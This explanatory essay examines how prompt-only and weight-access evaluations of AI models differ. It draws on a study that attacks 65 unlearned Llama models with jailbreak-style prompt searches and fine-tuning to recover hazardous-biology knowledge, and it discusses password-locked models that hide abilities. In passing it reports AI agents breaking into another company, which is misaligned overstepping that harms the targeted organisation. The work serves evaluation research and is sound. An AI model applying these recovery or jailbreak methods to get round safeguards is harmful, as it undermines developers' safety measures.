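# Using open-weight models to measure the gap between black-box and white-box elicitation

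## Access levels and the measurement problem

Elicitation means getting an AI model to show abilities or knowledge that it has but does not show by default. Developers, government institutes and independent laboratories do this to find out, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The methods they can use depend on how much access the developer gives them. Evaluators with black-box access can only choose the inputs and see the outputs. Evaluators with white-box access can also read the model's internal activations, compute gradients and change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Many of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and outsiders use the model through an interface. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, allow both kinds of test on the same model,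 so researchers use them to measure how much black-box evaluators miss.

### Why prompting gives a lower bound

An evaluator who can only prompt tries some number of prompts and reports the best score among them. An untried prompt might do better, and trying it can never lower the best score already found. With T for the prompts tried, X for all possible prompts and S(x) for the score under prompt x:

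max S(x) over T ≤ max S(x) over X

The right-hand side is the most that any prompt could extract, and no search comes near covering X. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) allows 10^100 different strings of 20 tokens. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that such strings vastly outnumber the particles in the known universe, and conclude that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the more general point that a finite number of queries cannot support any guarantee about a black-box system unless the auditor adds assumptions.

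In practice, evaluators assume that the model would have responded to untried prompts much as it did to the ones they tried. This is often reasonable for average behaviour, but it is a bad assumption for jailbreaks and backdoors, where one odd string changes what the model does. Casper and colleagues list both among the failures that ordinary test sets miss. A password-locked model is a clear example. Researchers train it to perform badly on a task unless a set string appears in the prompt, so someone without the string can ask it thousands of ordinary questions and see only the bad performance.

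The inequality also depends on the score reflecting the model rather than the prompt. A prompt that leaks hints about the answers would push the score above the model's ability, so the score would no longer be a lower bound. Che and colleagues guard against this by building universal attacks, which are single strings that have to work across many questions.

The shortfall is the difference between the performance that prompts elicit and what the model can actually do, and an evaluator limited to prompting knows only the first. A model that lacks an ability produces the same transcripts as one that has it but does not show it on any prompt tried, so studying the transcripts further does not help distinguish them. Estimating the shortfall requires a second measurement of the same model, using a method that does not depend on prompting. Outsiders cannot make that measurement on a model they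 may only prompt.

### The levels of access

At the most basic level of access, the evaluator sends text to the model and receives text back. Even this level varies, because the developer decides which version of the model the evaluator can query. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) counts several more permissive arrangements as black-box: a "helpful-only" variant without harmlessness training, safety filters switched off, or a view of the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). A helpful-only variant matters a good deal for elicitation because it removes much of the refusal problem without requiring access to the weights.

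Some interfaces also offer prefilling and token probabilities. With prefilling, the evaluator writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, class this as black-box because the evaluator still only supplies and samples tokens, though many users of a chat product could not do it. Token probabilities show the probability the model assigned to possible next tokens at each position. An evaluator can use them to see that a prompt has moved the model closer to an answer even when the visible reply has not changed. Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues both call access to these probabilities grey-box. Developers have a reason to withhold them, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture.

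Activations are the intermediate values a model computes as it processes a text. A gradient shows how much a slight change to each input or weight would change a chosen result, so an evaluator can search in a promising direction where a black-box searcher has to guess. An evaluator with access to both can optimise prompts, look for traces of a concept in the activations, or alter the activations directly while the model runs, though altering them already counts as tampering.

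The last level is changing the weights, by training the model further or deleting some of its parameters. An evaluator can do this without holding the weights. Che and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which researchers jailbroke the closed model GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for broader access of this kind, in which auditors can run any white-box procedure on the developer's servers but cannot copy the parameters.

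Researchers define these labels differently, most clearly for fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and reserve white-box for cases where the evaluator also chooses the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies custom fine-tuning as "outside-the-box" access, together with training data, source code and documentation. A report that an evaluator had "grey-box access" therefore leaves open whether anyone changed the weights. Measuring what prompts miss requires knowing this, and fine-tuning through an interface counts as tampering whatever the label.

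### What outside evaluators have had

The question took its present form in a January 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues. At the time, the publicly known outside audits of leading closed models had consisted mainly of prompting. The paper argues that gradient-guided attacks find failures that unguided search misses, that brief fine-tuning can restore abilities a developer tried to remove, and that studying a model's internals can give evidence that a failure is absent, whereas prompting can only show that one is present. It also argues that white-box audits find more problems even in a system that the public will only prompt. These arguments rest on a survey of techniques, and some of the strongest evidence comes from image models. The survey does not establish how large the gap between black-box and white-box audits is for a given language model.

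*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by contrast, treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists its advantages, including that the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This is a fair argument against tampering, since a fine-tuned copy is no longer the system people use. The two papers are compatible, because the minimum access for an informative audit can still be too little. Whether an evaluator should press for more depends on how much the extra access would reveal.

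Practice in 2025 stayed close to the minimum. OpenAI wrote in response to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints and final launch candidates of its o3. Charnock and colleagues report that the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, whereas at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. By their reading of the code, black-box access with minimal information currently counts as "best practice". In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, all through an interface. Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, this is still black-box access, though a good form of it.

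AI companies gave outside assessors more access in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, except to the model architecture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms. The interpretability company Goodfire will analyse model internals, while METR may sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and carry out "elicitation experiments". The terms quoted for METR do not mention fine-tuning. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it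 won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have "very narrow scopes to their access". Assessors can learn a great deal about a company's safety work by reading documents and interviewing staff, but measuring the gap between black-box and white-box elicitation requires altering the model and comparing the result with the best that prompts achieved.

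### Training methods and measures

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a new and usually small set of examples. For each batch, the training program measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, computes the gradient of that error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, it trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), and the model computes with W + BA. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, the rank that Che and colleagues used, the addition has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million frozen ones. Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model while keeping its other abilities, typically with a "forget set" of unwanted material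 and a "retain set" of harmless text. If it works, an attack should find no knowledge to recover. Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests without removing the underlying knowledge, so an attack only has to get past the refusal.

Most of the measurements use one of two metrics. One is WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, on which guessing scores 25%. Researchers read a fall to about 25% after unlearning as a sign that the knowledge is gone or inaccessible, and a rise after an attack as a sign that it was still there. The questions test whether a model can pick out correct facts, not whether it could guide anybody through laboratory work.

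StrongREJECT measures how fully a model complies with harmful requests. An automated grader scores each reply from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a specific and usable one. The benchmark is best suited to models trained to refuse. A rise of 0.3 on StrongREJECT is not equivalent to a rise of 30 percentage points on WMDP-Bio, so an average of the two would not be meaningful.

### The access gap

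For one model and one task, the access gap is the best score reached with tampering minus the best score reached with inputs alone:

Access gap = max S(a) over tampering attacks a − max S(b) over input-space attacks b

An input-space attack changes only the text that the model receives. A tampering attack changes the weights or the internal activations.

In an invented example, an unlearned model scores 28% on WMDP-Bio when an evaluator simply asks the questions. The best input-space attack raises this to 36%, and the best fine-tuning attack to 62%. The access gap is 62 − 36 = 26 percentage points. Subtracting the plain score of 28% instead would give 34 points, which overstates the gap because the input-space attack gains eight of those points without fine-tuning.

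The access gap also differs from the shortfall of the prompt test. If a prompt nobody has thought of would reach 45%, the shortfall is 45 − 36 = 9 points, and the gap of 26 overstates it. That may be welcome for safety purposes, because the tampering score then serves as a conservative estimate that errs towards overstating what an attacker could extract. But the formula doesn't guarantee an overestimate. If some undiscovered prompt would reach 70%, the tampering score of 62% is too low.

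Both terms also depend on effort. The gap looks too large when too little effort goes into prompting and too small when too little goes into fine-tuning. It can even be negative if the prompts are good and the fine-tuning is poor. Separately, if the fine-tuning data teaches the model the answers, the first term, 62%, no longer measures what the model knew before fine-tuning.

### Kind of attack and access needed

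An attack is "input-space" if it changes only the model's input, whatever access the attacker needed to build it. The result is text that anyone could paste into a prompt, so it can be mistaken for a "black-box" attack even when finding that text took much more than prompting the model. Che and colleagues used five input-space attacks in their study of 65 unlearned models, the central experiment on this subject. The table gives the access needed to build each attack directly on its target and the number of backward passes (the computations that produce gradients) in their implementation.

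| Input-space attack | How the attacker finds the text | Access needed to build it | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) | Swaps tokens in a starting prompt, guided by gradients | Gradients | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | Searches over input tokens, guided by gradients | Gradients | 10–50 |
| BEAST | Runs a beam search guided by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model finds a text | Token probabilities | 0 |
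| PAIR | Has a second model write a text and revise it in the light of the result | Text in and out | 0 |
| Hand-written prompt | Writes and revises it by hand | Text in and out | 0 |

An evaluator with plain black-box access can use only PAIR and the hand-written prompt. In the version of PAIR that Che and colleagues ran, a second language model proposes a suffix, the researchers append it to a batch of questions, and the second model receives the target's accuracy and tries again. The hand-written prompt presented the questions as part of an answer key that experts had checked. The evaluator can also use BEAST if the interface returns token probabilities. GCG and AutoPrompt require the weights or an interface that computes gradients.

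An evaluator with only prompt access can get some of the benefit of gradients by building a gradient-guided attack on an open-weight model and trying the resulting string on a closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. Che and colleagues also ran GCG as a transfer attack, using strings built on one model against another. However, all their models descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so transfer between them should be easier than between an open-weight model and an unrelated closed one. How much an evaluator gains from transfer will vary from case to case.

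Treating "input-space" as another word for "black-box" therefore understates how much limited access lowers the measured score. In the invented example, suppose that the 36% came from GCG, and that the better of PAIR and the hand-written prompt reached only 32%. The access gap as defined is still 26 points, but an evaluator who could only send prompts would have reached 32% and missed 30 points. A study that reports 26 points as the effect of black-box access understates it by four points, and readers can correct for this only if the study reports each attack's score separately.

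## What access to weights can add in theory

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also send the model prompts. It follows that white-box access never reveals less than black-box access, provided that both evaluators can search without limit. Let B be the set of tests that need only prompts, and W the set of tests that someone with the weights can run. Every test in B is also in W, and adding members to a set cannot lower its maximum, so:

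max score over W ≥ max score over B

This assumes that both evaluators test the same model, with the same system prompt and tools, and score it in the same way.

### Why containment does not settle real comparisons

Unlimited search is an odd standard for weights because W includes training the model on the answer key. That would bring almost any model close to 100% on WMDP-Bio, so the left-hand side would measure what fine-tuning can teach. Studies therefore compare particular methods under finite budgets, where the containment argument no longer applies because an evaluator who spends a week fine-tuning has a week less to work on prompts.

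The access gap also compares tampering with prompting, and fine-tuning alone does not automatically cover what prompting can do. Fine-tuning for zero steps returns the original model with its plain score, which may be well below its best prompted score. To match a good prompt, a short training run would have to find a weight change that affects every question as the prompt does. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a technical report written with Claude Opus 5.5, makes the same distinction formally. In its scheme, full fine-tuning can reproduce the result of any method that changes weights, including LoRA. Trained prefixes fall outside the scheme because they extend the network and leave its weights unchanged. Some weight change might still imitate a given prompt, but the classification does not guarantee one.

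The measured gap can therefore be negative. In Che and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70% on WMDP-Bio before any unlearning. The best input-space attack raised this to 75% and the best tampering attack to 71%, a gap of −4 percentage points. Nobody had suppressed the model's knowledge of biology, so tampering probably had little to restore. An evaluator with the weights could still have run both kinds of attack and reported 75%, but one who ran only tampering attacks would have reported 71%.

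### Searching prompts and searching weights

No prompt search is exhaustive. A 128,000-token vocabulary allows roughly 10^102 strings of 20 tokens. An evaluator who tried a billion strings a second for a billion years would cover fewer than one in 10^76 of them.

However, the difficulty of a search depends more on how rare good solutions are, and on whether a failed attempt shows where to look next, than on the size of the space. If one string in a million worked, random guessing would take about a million tries on average, however many strings there were. The space of possible weights is also enormous, since an 8B model has about eight billion weights and each can vary continuously.

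Access to weights lets an evaluator train the model by gradient descent. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every weight, and unless the gradient is zero, a small enough step against it lowers the error on the training examples. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee the best weights, but it can improve the current ones with little computation. Prompts are harder to improve this way because tokens can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Even GCG has to run the model on candidate replacements to see which of them help. Che and colleagues found that their tampering attacks needed less computation than state-of-the-art input-space attacks, counted in passes through the model.

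Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that searching for text prompts is computationally hard. They considered a transformer (the type of network behind current language models), a set of questions with desired answers, and a target loss. They showed that deciding whether any prompt reaches that loss is NP-complete, even with a single question, if the prompt's length may grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. Finding the best such prompt is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm solves every case.

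This is a worst-case result. The proof uses a transformer built to encode a logic puzzle, and trained models may be much easier to prompt. Finding the best weights for a neural network is also NP-hard in general, so the theorem alone is not a reason to prefer tampering. It does rule out a general-purpose prompt optimiser that an evaluator could run and be sure of finding the maximum.

### Prompts that bring out unlikely behaviour

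A prompt that elicits a behaviour may exist even when it is hard to find. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, such a prompt exists even for behaviour that a model almost never shows by default. Their abstract describes the result as covering any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem requires more than that.

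They score sentences from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and write the unprompted model's distribution over text as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the ill-behaved one. The theorem assumes that α is above zero and that P₋ behaves badly under every prompt, with an expected score that never rises above some negative number γ. It also assumes that the two components stay distinguishable. Each further sentence sampled from P₋ must, on average, be more likely under P₋ than under P₊, by a log-likelihood ratio of more than β. Given all this, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is:

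(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The prompt is text sampled from P₋, and each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by roughly e^β. After n sentences the odds are about αe^(βn), which eventually becomes large however small α is. In experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18–30 and β at 5–20 for behaviours such as agreeableness. If log 1/α = 20, the ill-behaved component has a weight of about two in a billion. With β = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula then gives 2.6, so three sentences are enough. Making the weight a thousand times smaller adds only 0.7 of a sentence.

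The theorem requires a component of the model that produces the behaviour whatever the prompt. Non-zero probability is not enough, because a language model gives some probability to every string, including a correct recipe that it could only produce by luck, and the theorem does not make that luck repeatable. Refusal training plausibly leaves such a component in place, since the knowledge remains. After unlearning, it is less clear that any component still answers correctly. Where the assumptions hold, a short prompt that elicits the behaviour exists, so a large access gap means that the evaluators failed to find one.

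The experiments also show how access to weights can help find that prompt. Wolf and colleagues could not extract P₋ from Llama 2 13B chat, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the bad behaviour and sampled text from it. When they fed this text to the original model, the model showed the behaviour after about three sentences, close to the theoretical estimate. This is an input-space attack, but the researchers built it by tampering. A black-box evaluator would have had to write the text by hand or take it from another model.

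In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) also treat a prompt as evidence, and they identify cases in which no amount of evidence is enough. They consider an ideal predictor trained on many tasks. For any single task that had non-zero probability in training, some prompt makes the predictor close to optimal, but there may be no such prompt for a mixture of tasks or for a task that needs substantially new behaviour.

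One experiment tested this on small networks trained to predict flips of coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Prompting could adapt the networks to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, but only changing the weights could fully adapt them to a half-and-half mixture of 20% coins and 80% coins. More flips make a predictor surer of one bias, and no sequence of flips can convey that the bias is either 20% or 80% and nothing in between. The network can represent each coin separately, so a prompt may fall short of fine-tuning even when every part of the target is familiar.

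### What a prefix can change inside the network

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) looks instead at the computation inside a transformer. It compares ordinary text with soft prompts, which are trained vectors used in place of word vectors, and with prefix-tuning, which trains such vectors at every layer. Every text prompt corresponds to some soft prompt, and every soft prompt to some prefix, but the reverse is false in both cases. Any limit on what prefixes can do therefore also applies to text placed before a question. Soft prompts and prefixes count as tampering here because no string of text produces them.

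In an attention layer, the output at each position is a weighted average of information from the positions it attends to, with weights that sum to one. Suppose a one-vector prefix takes a share a of the attention at some position. Then every other weight shrinks by the same factor, and the output changes from t to:

t′ = a × v + (1 − a) × t

The vector v depends on the prefix, not on the question. If a position gives 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another, a prefix that takes half of the attention leaves the two words with 30% and 20%, which is still a ratio of 3:2. Fine-tuning can change that ratio.

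The derivation holds when the inputs to the layer stay the same, as they do in the first layer. In later layers, the shifted outputs can alter the attention pattern. Petrov and colleagues argue that this effect is still weaker than fine-tuning, but they do not fully analyze deep networks. Their result also may not cover text placed after the question, where Che and colleagues' version of PAIR puts its suffix.

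The experiments used small transformers, one of which had learned only to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning with a single vector scored 0%. Another had learned four tasks with nothing to indicate which one to perform, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. Prefixes raised accuracy on the chosen task to 90–98%. A prefix could also combine two learned skills, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy. On a counting task that needed a new skill, a prefix scored 0% and a LoRA with the same number of trainable parameters scored 92%.

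In the 2023 version of their paper, Petrov and colleagues concluded that prompts and prefixes are "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and cannot learn new tasks that require new attention patterns. In the version published in 2024, they softened these claims to "potentially less expressive" and "may not be able to". The softer wording fits the evidence better because the models were small. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) also disputes their explanation, reporting experiments in which prefixes changed attention patterns significantly and still performed badly. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since a prefix that draws a lot of attention changes the overall pattern even if the other words receive the same attention relative to each other.

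Other work finds that soft prompts can do more. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions, given a suitable soft prompt. The network has learned nothing, so the information about the function must come from the prompt's vectors, which Hsu and Lai construct from sample values of the function. An attack that perturbs a model's input vectors could in principle supply an ability in the same way, so its success would not prove that the model already had the ability.

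Text prompts are more restricted. Yu and colleagues proved that for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can reach a low loss on every possible set of answers through polynomial-length text prompts. They also found that a prompt much shorter than the answer barely changes the average loss per token. This limit matters less for jailbreaks because a model usually refuses in the first few words of its reply, and changing those words hardly changes the average loss over a thousand tokens.

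These results leave open two explanations for the access gap. The model may have the ability, in which case a suitable prompt may well exist and the gap reflects how hard it is to find. Or the model may lack the ability and fine-tuning may produce it where no prompt could, in which case the gap overstates what anyone could extract through an interface. An evaluator cannot determine from the theorems which explanation applies to a particular unlearned model.

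### Prediction and bound

An evaluator who wants to use a tampering test to judge the risk from prompts needs evidence about how the two kinds of attack compare across models. There are two claims to test. The first, called prediction, is that models more vulnerable to tampering are also more vulnerable to prompts. The second, called the bound, is that tampering success is at least as high as prompt success on each model. If the bound holds, a tampering score is a conservative estimate of the risk from prompts.

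Either claim can be true without the other. The table gives invented scores for four models under the best prompt attack and under two tampering methods.

| Model | Best prompt attack | Tampering method A | Tampering method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 30% | 75% |
| 2 | 45% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 55% | 50% | 70% |
| 4 | 65% | 60% | 75% |

Method A's scores have a correlation of 1 with the prompt scores, but they are five points lower for all four models, so they fail as an upper bound. An evaluator who knew about this gap could add five points and predict the prompt scores exactly, but one who treated Method A's scores as a ceiling would underestimate every model.

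With method B, the bound holds on all four models, but the tampering scores have zero correlation with the prompt scores. Models 1 and 4 get the same tampering score, although prompts extract 30 points more from model 4. The bound is also loose, by 40 points for model 1 and 10 points for model 4. Assigning 100% to every model would also give a valid upper bound, so a bound is useful only if it is reasonably tight.

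The bound is also harder to test than prediction. A single prompt that beats the tampering score disproves the bound for that model, but a study can't prove it because nobody can try every prompt. Researchers can make the test more demanding by including prompt attacks they didn't use to choose the tampering methods.

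## Prompt and tampering attacks on 65 unlearned models

Testing either claim requires many models that differ in how well they resist attack, and an independent estimate of what each one knows. Che and colleagues created such a set by using eight unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They then attacked every resulting model with both prompts and tampering. The original model answers 70% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, which gives a rough upper limit on what an attack could recover. Evaluators usually don't have such a limit.

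All eight methods used the same forget set, 1,600 passages from biology papers that the makers of WMDP had selected for removal, and the same retain set, up to 1,600 passages from Wikipedia. Che and colleagues saved eight checkpoints (copies of the weights) at even intervals during each training run, which gave them 64 models. The 65th was a public model from the developers of TAR, one of the eight methods. Che's team chose training settings that made unlearning gradual, so the models should range from ones that had lost only part of the knowledge to ones that had apparently lost nearly all of it. A smaller companion experiment applied the same kinds of attack to nine existing variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests.

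### How the unlearning methods work

Gradient Difference (GradDiff) trains the model to predict the forget set badly while still predicting the retain set well. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model to respond to the unwanted topic the way a model without that knowledge would.

Most of the other methods target the model's internal activations. Random Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) disturbs the activations for hazardous text and preserves those for harmless text. RMU+LAT adds latent adversarial training, in which the model must suppress the knowledge while an adversary perturbs its activations during training on the forget set. Representation Noising (RepNoise) makes the activations for hazardous text resemble random noise. PullBack & proJect (PB&J) uses projections to flatten the activations along directions chosen to hurt performance on the forget set as much as possible while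 changing other outputs as little as possible.

Representation Rerouting (RR), also called circuit breaking, trains the model until hazardous text produces activations at right angles to those it produced before. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtering hazardous biology out of training data, describes the aim as scrambling the model's processing of such text so that no information about it remains in a simple linear form.

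Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) trains a model to resist fine-tuning attacks by simulating them. At each training step, it fine-tunes the model for a few steps as an attacker would, then adjusts the weights to make that attack less effective.

### The attacks and why they had to be universal

The five input-space attacks were GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, PAIR and the hand-written prompt. Che and colleagues also tried translating the questions and putting many examples in front of them, but dropped both attacks because they consistently failed. The table describes the six tampering attacks. A forward pass is one run of the model on its input.

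| Tampering attack | What the attacker does | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding perturbation | Adds a trained disturbance of limited size to the vectors for the test's opening sentence | 600 | 600 |
| Latent perturbation | Does the same to the activations at layer 5 | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | Removes the 15% of weights that seem to matter least | 224 | 0 |
| Benign LoRA | Trains a low-rank addition on Wikipedia text | 1–16 | 1–16 |
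| LoRA | Trains a low-rank addition on biology papers | 1–16 | 1–16 |
| Full-parameter fine-tuning | Trains all the weights on biology papers | 1–16 | 1–16 |

Every attack had to be universal, using the same string, disturbance or set of changed weights for all the questions. If an attacker could use the answer key to optimise a separate string for each question, the search could find one that makes the model print "C" whenever the answer is C, regardless of the question's content. A model with no knowledge of biology could then score close to 100%. A single string that always produces "C" would be right only about a quarter of the time. If one string raises the score well above that across many questions, the result is more likely to reflect knowledge in the model.

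Che and colleagues used 64 held-out questions from WMDP-Bio to build every attack except fine-tuning. They placed BEAST's string between the question and the answer choices, because a search with access to the choices might have leaked them into the string.

These precautions make the scores easier to interpret, but they also weaken the input-space attacks. Someone who wants the answer to one question can rephrase it twenty times and follow up on whatever looks promising, which is impossible with a universal string. The best prompt scores in the study may therefore be lower than a determined user would reach. The same restriction has little effect on fine-tuning, since the changed weights apply to every question anyway.

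### The unlearning score

A model can fall to 25% on WMDP-Bio because it has lost its knowledge of biology or because it can no longer do anything. Che and colleagues therefore scored each unlearned model M′ on how much more it had lost in biology than in general ability, compared with the original model M:

Unlearning score = ([WMDP(M) − WMDP(M′)] − [U(M) − U(M′)]) / [WMDP(M) − 0.25]

WMDP is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 0.25. U, for utility, is a weighted average of three general tests. MMLU and AGIEval are multiple-choice and each have a weight of ¼. MT-Bench has a weight of ½ because it asks for long written answers and is the only one of the three that measures fluency. Its scores run up to 10, so the researchers divided them by 10.

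The original model scored 0.64 on MMLU, 0.41 on AGIEval and 0.78 on MT-Bench, and the RR model 0.61, 0.44 and 0.76. Their utilities are:

U(M) = ¼ × 0.64 + ¼ × 0.41 + ½ × 0.78 ≈ 0.65

U(M′) = ¼ × 0.61 + ¼ × 0.44 + ½ × 0.76 ≈ 0.64

RR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, so its score is:

([0.70 − 0.26] − [0.65 − 0.64]) / [0.70 − 0.25] = 0.43 / 0.45 ≈ 0.96

A score of 1 would mean that the model guesses at random on hazardous biology and is as good as before at everything else. The original model scores 0 by definition. Ruining the model does not raise its score, because the loss of utility cancels the gain from unlearning. On the page for the released models, Che and colleagues give the random-guess baselines as 0.25 for the multiple-choice tests and 0.10 for MT-Bench. A model at the baseline on every test would score about −0.06.

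The formula has no term for attacks, so it measures how well a method suppresses knowledge when someone asks the questions directly. A method can score high even if the knowledge is still in the weights.

### The gap for each method

The table shows the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score for each method.

| Model | Unlearning score | Accuracy before attack | Best input-space attack | Best tampering attack | Access gap (points) |
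|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% | −4 |
| GradDiff | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% | 40 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% | 23 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% | 25 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% | 35 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% | 33 |
| RR | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% | 38 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% | 7 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% | 32 |

GradDiff and TAR damaged the model's writing too badly for it to be deployable. For the other six methods, the gap ranges from 23 to 38 points and averages 31. Of these, RR has the highest unlearning score and the largest gap. It lowered the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy by 44 points. The best input-space attack recovered 2 of those points, and the best tampering attack recovered 40. An evaluator who ran only the five input-space attacks would have reported 28% accuracy and might reasonably have concluded that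 the knowledge was gone.

The choice of attack also changes which method looks best. Under prompt attacks, RR does better than RMU (28% against 34%), so a developer who tested only with prompts would choose RR. Under tampering, RMU does better (57% against 66%), though neither result is good for a developer who plans to release the weights.

Prompt attacks raised ELM's score on WMDP-Bio by 14 points, RMU's by eight and RMU+LAT's by seven. They raised scores for the other five methods by one or two points, which may be noise. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, so the standard error on a score of 28% is about 1.3 points, and reporting the best of five attacks favours lucky results.

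GCG and AutoPrompt were the two most effective input-space attacks, but an evaluator with only black-box access could not have built them. If the remaining attacks had gained nothing on ELM, such an evaluator would have reported 24% and missed 47 points, compared with an access gap of 33 points. For RR, excluding GCG and AutoPrompt would change the gap by at most two points, because the best input-space attack gained only two.

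Averaging may also inflate the gap. According to the paper's appendix, results for gradient-guided attacks are averages unless otherwise specified. If this applies to the best-input column, the single best string would have scored higher than the column shows.

Among the tampering attacks, the two that fine-tuned the model on biology papers were especially effective, so the last column mainly measures what an evaluator gains by training the model. An evaluator who could perturb the activations but not change the weights would probably have seen a smaller gap.

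### The original model and the two broken ones

The original model serves as a control. Tampering scored four points lower than prompting on this model, so it does not always produce higher test scores. The gaps of 23 points or more appear only in models whose knowledge someone has tried to suppress. Tampering raised the original model's score only from 70% to 71%, which also suggests that fine-tuning taught the models little new biology. However, a model that already knows the material may have less to learn from a few papers than one that has lost it.

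A prompt attack added five points to the original model's score, which can't be recovered knowledge because none had been removed. The researchers optimised most of the prompts on WMDP-Bio questions, and a string that suits the test's format could help the model use knowledge it already shows on most questions. This may also explain part of the gains from prompt attacks on the unlearned models.

TAR resisted tampering far better than the other methods, at 36%. But it also lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 0.78 to 0.12, barely above the baseline of 0.10, and its MMLU and AGIEval scores by ten points each. Because of these losses, Che and colleagues consider TAR's resistance unremarkable. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison, citing its cost, its delicacy and these earlier results.

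But broken fluency does not fully explain the result. GradDiff damaged the model just as badly, leaving it with 0.13 on MT-Bench and 0.52 on MMLU (TAR's MMLU score was 0.54), and fine-tuning still raised its score to 67%. TAR's rehearsal of fine-tuning attacks probably made the knowledge harder to recover with short training runs. An evaluator could not tell from a score of 36% alone whether the knowledge was gone or a longer or better-tuned attack would recover it.

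GradDiff's 40-point gap is the largest in the table, but some of it may come from fine-tuning repairing the broken model's general ability, which would raise its biology score too. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small project from a BlueDot Impact course, found this effect in another GradDiff version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training it on school mathematics raised its WMDP-Bio score from 26% to 54%, but also raised its MMLU score from 25% to 55%. Che and colleagues' GradDiff model started with a much higher MMLU score, so the effect should be smaller there. The six methods that kept the model fluent give a cleaner estimate of the gap.

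### What the attacks cost

The researchers used far fewer passes through the model for tampering than for prompt attacks, so by that measure, extra effort on tampering does not explain a large gap. GCG took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes, and AutoPrompt took half as many. Most of these passes test candidate tokens, and GCG's figures work out to 512 forward passes per gradient. PAIR took 1,920 forward passes and BEAST took 630.

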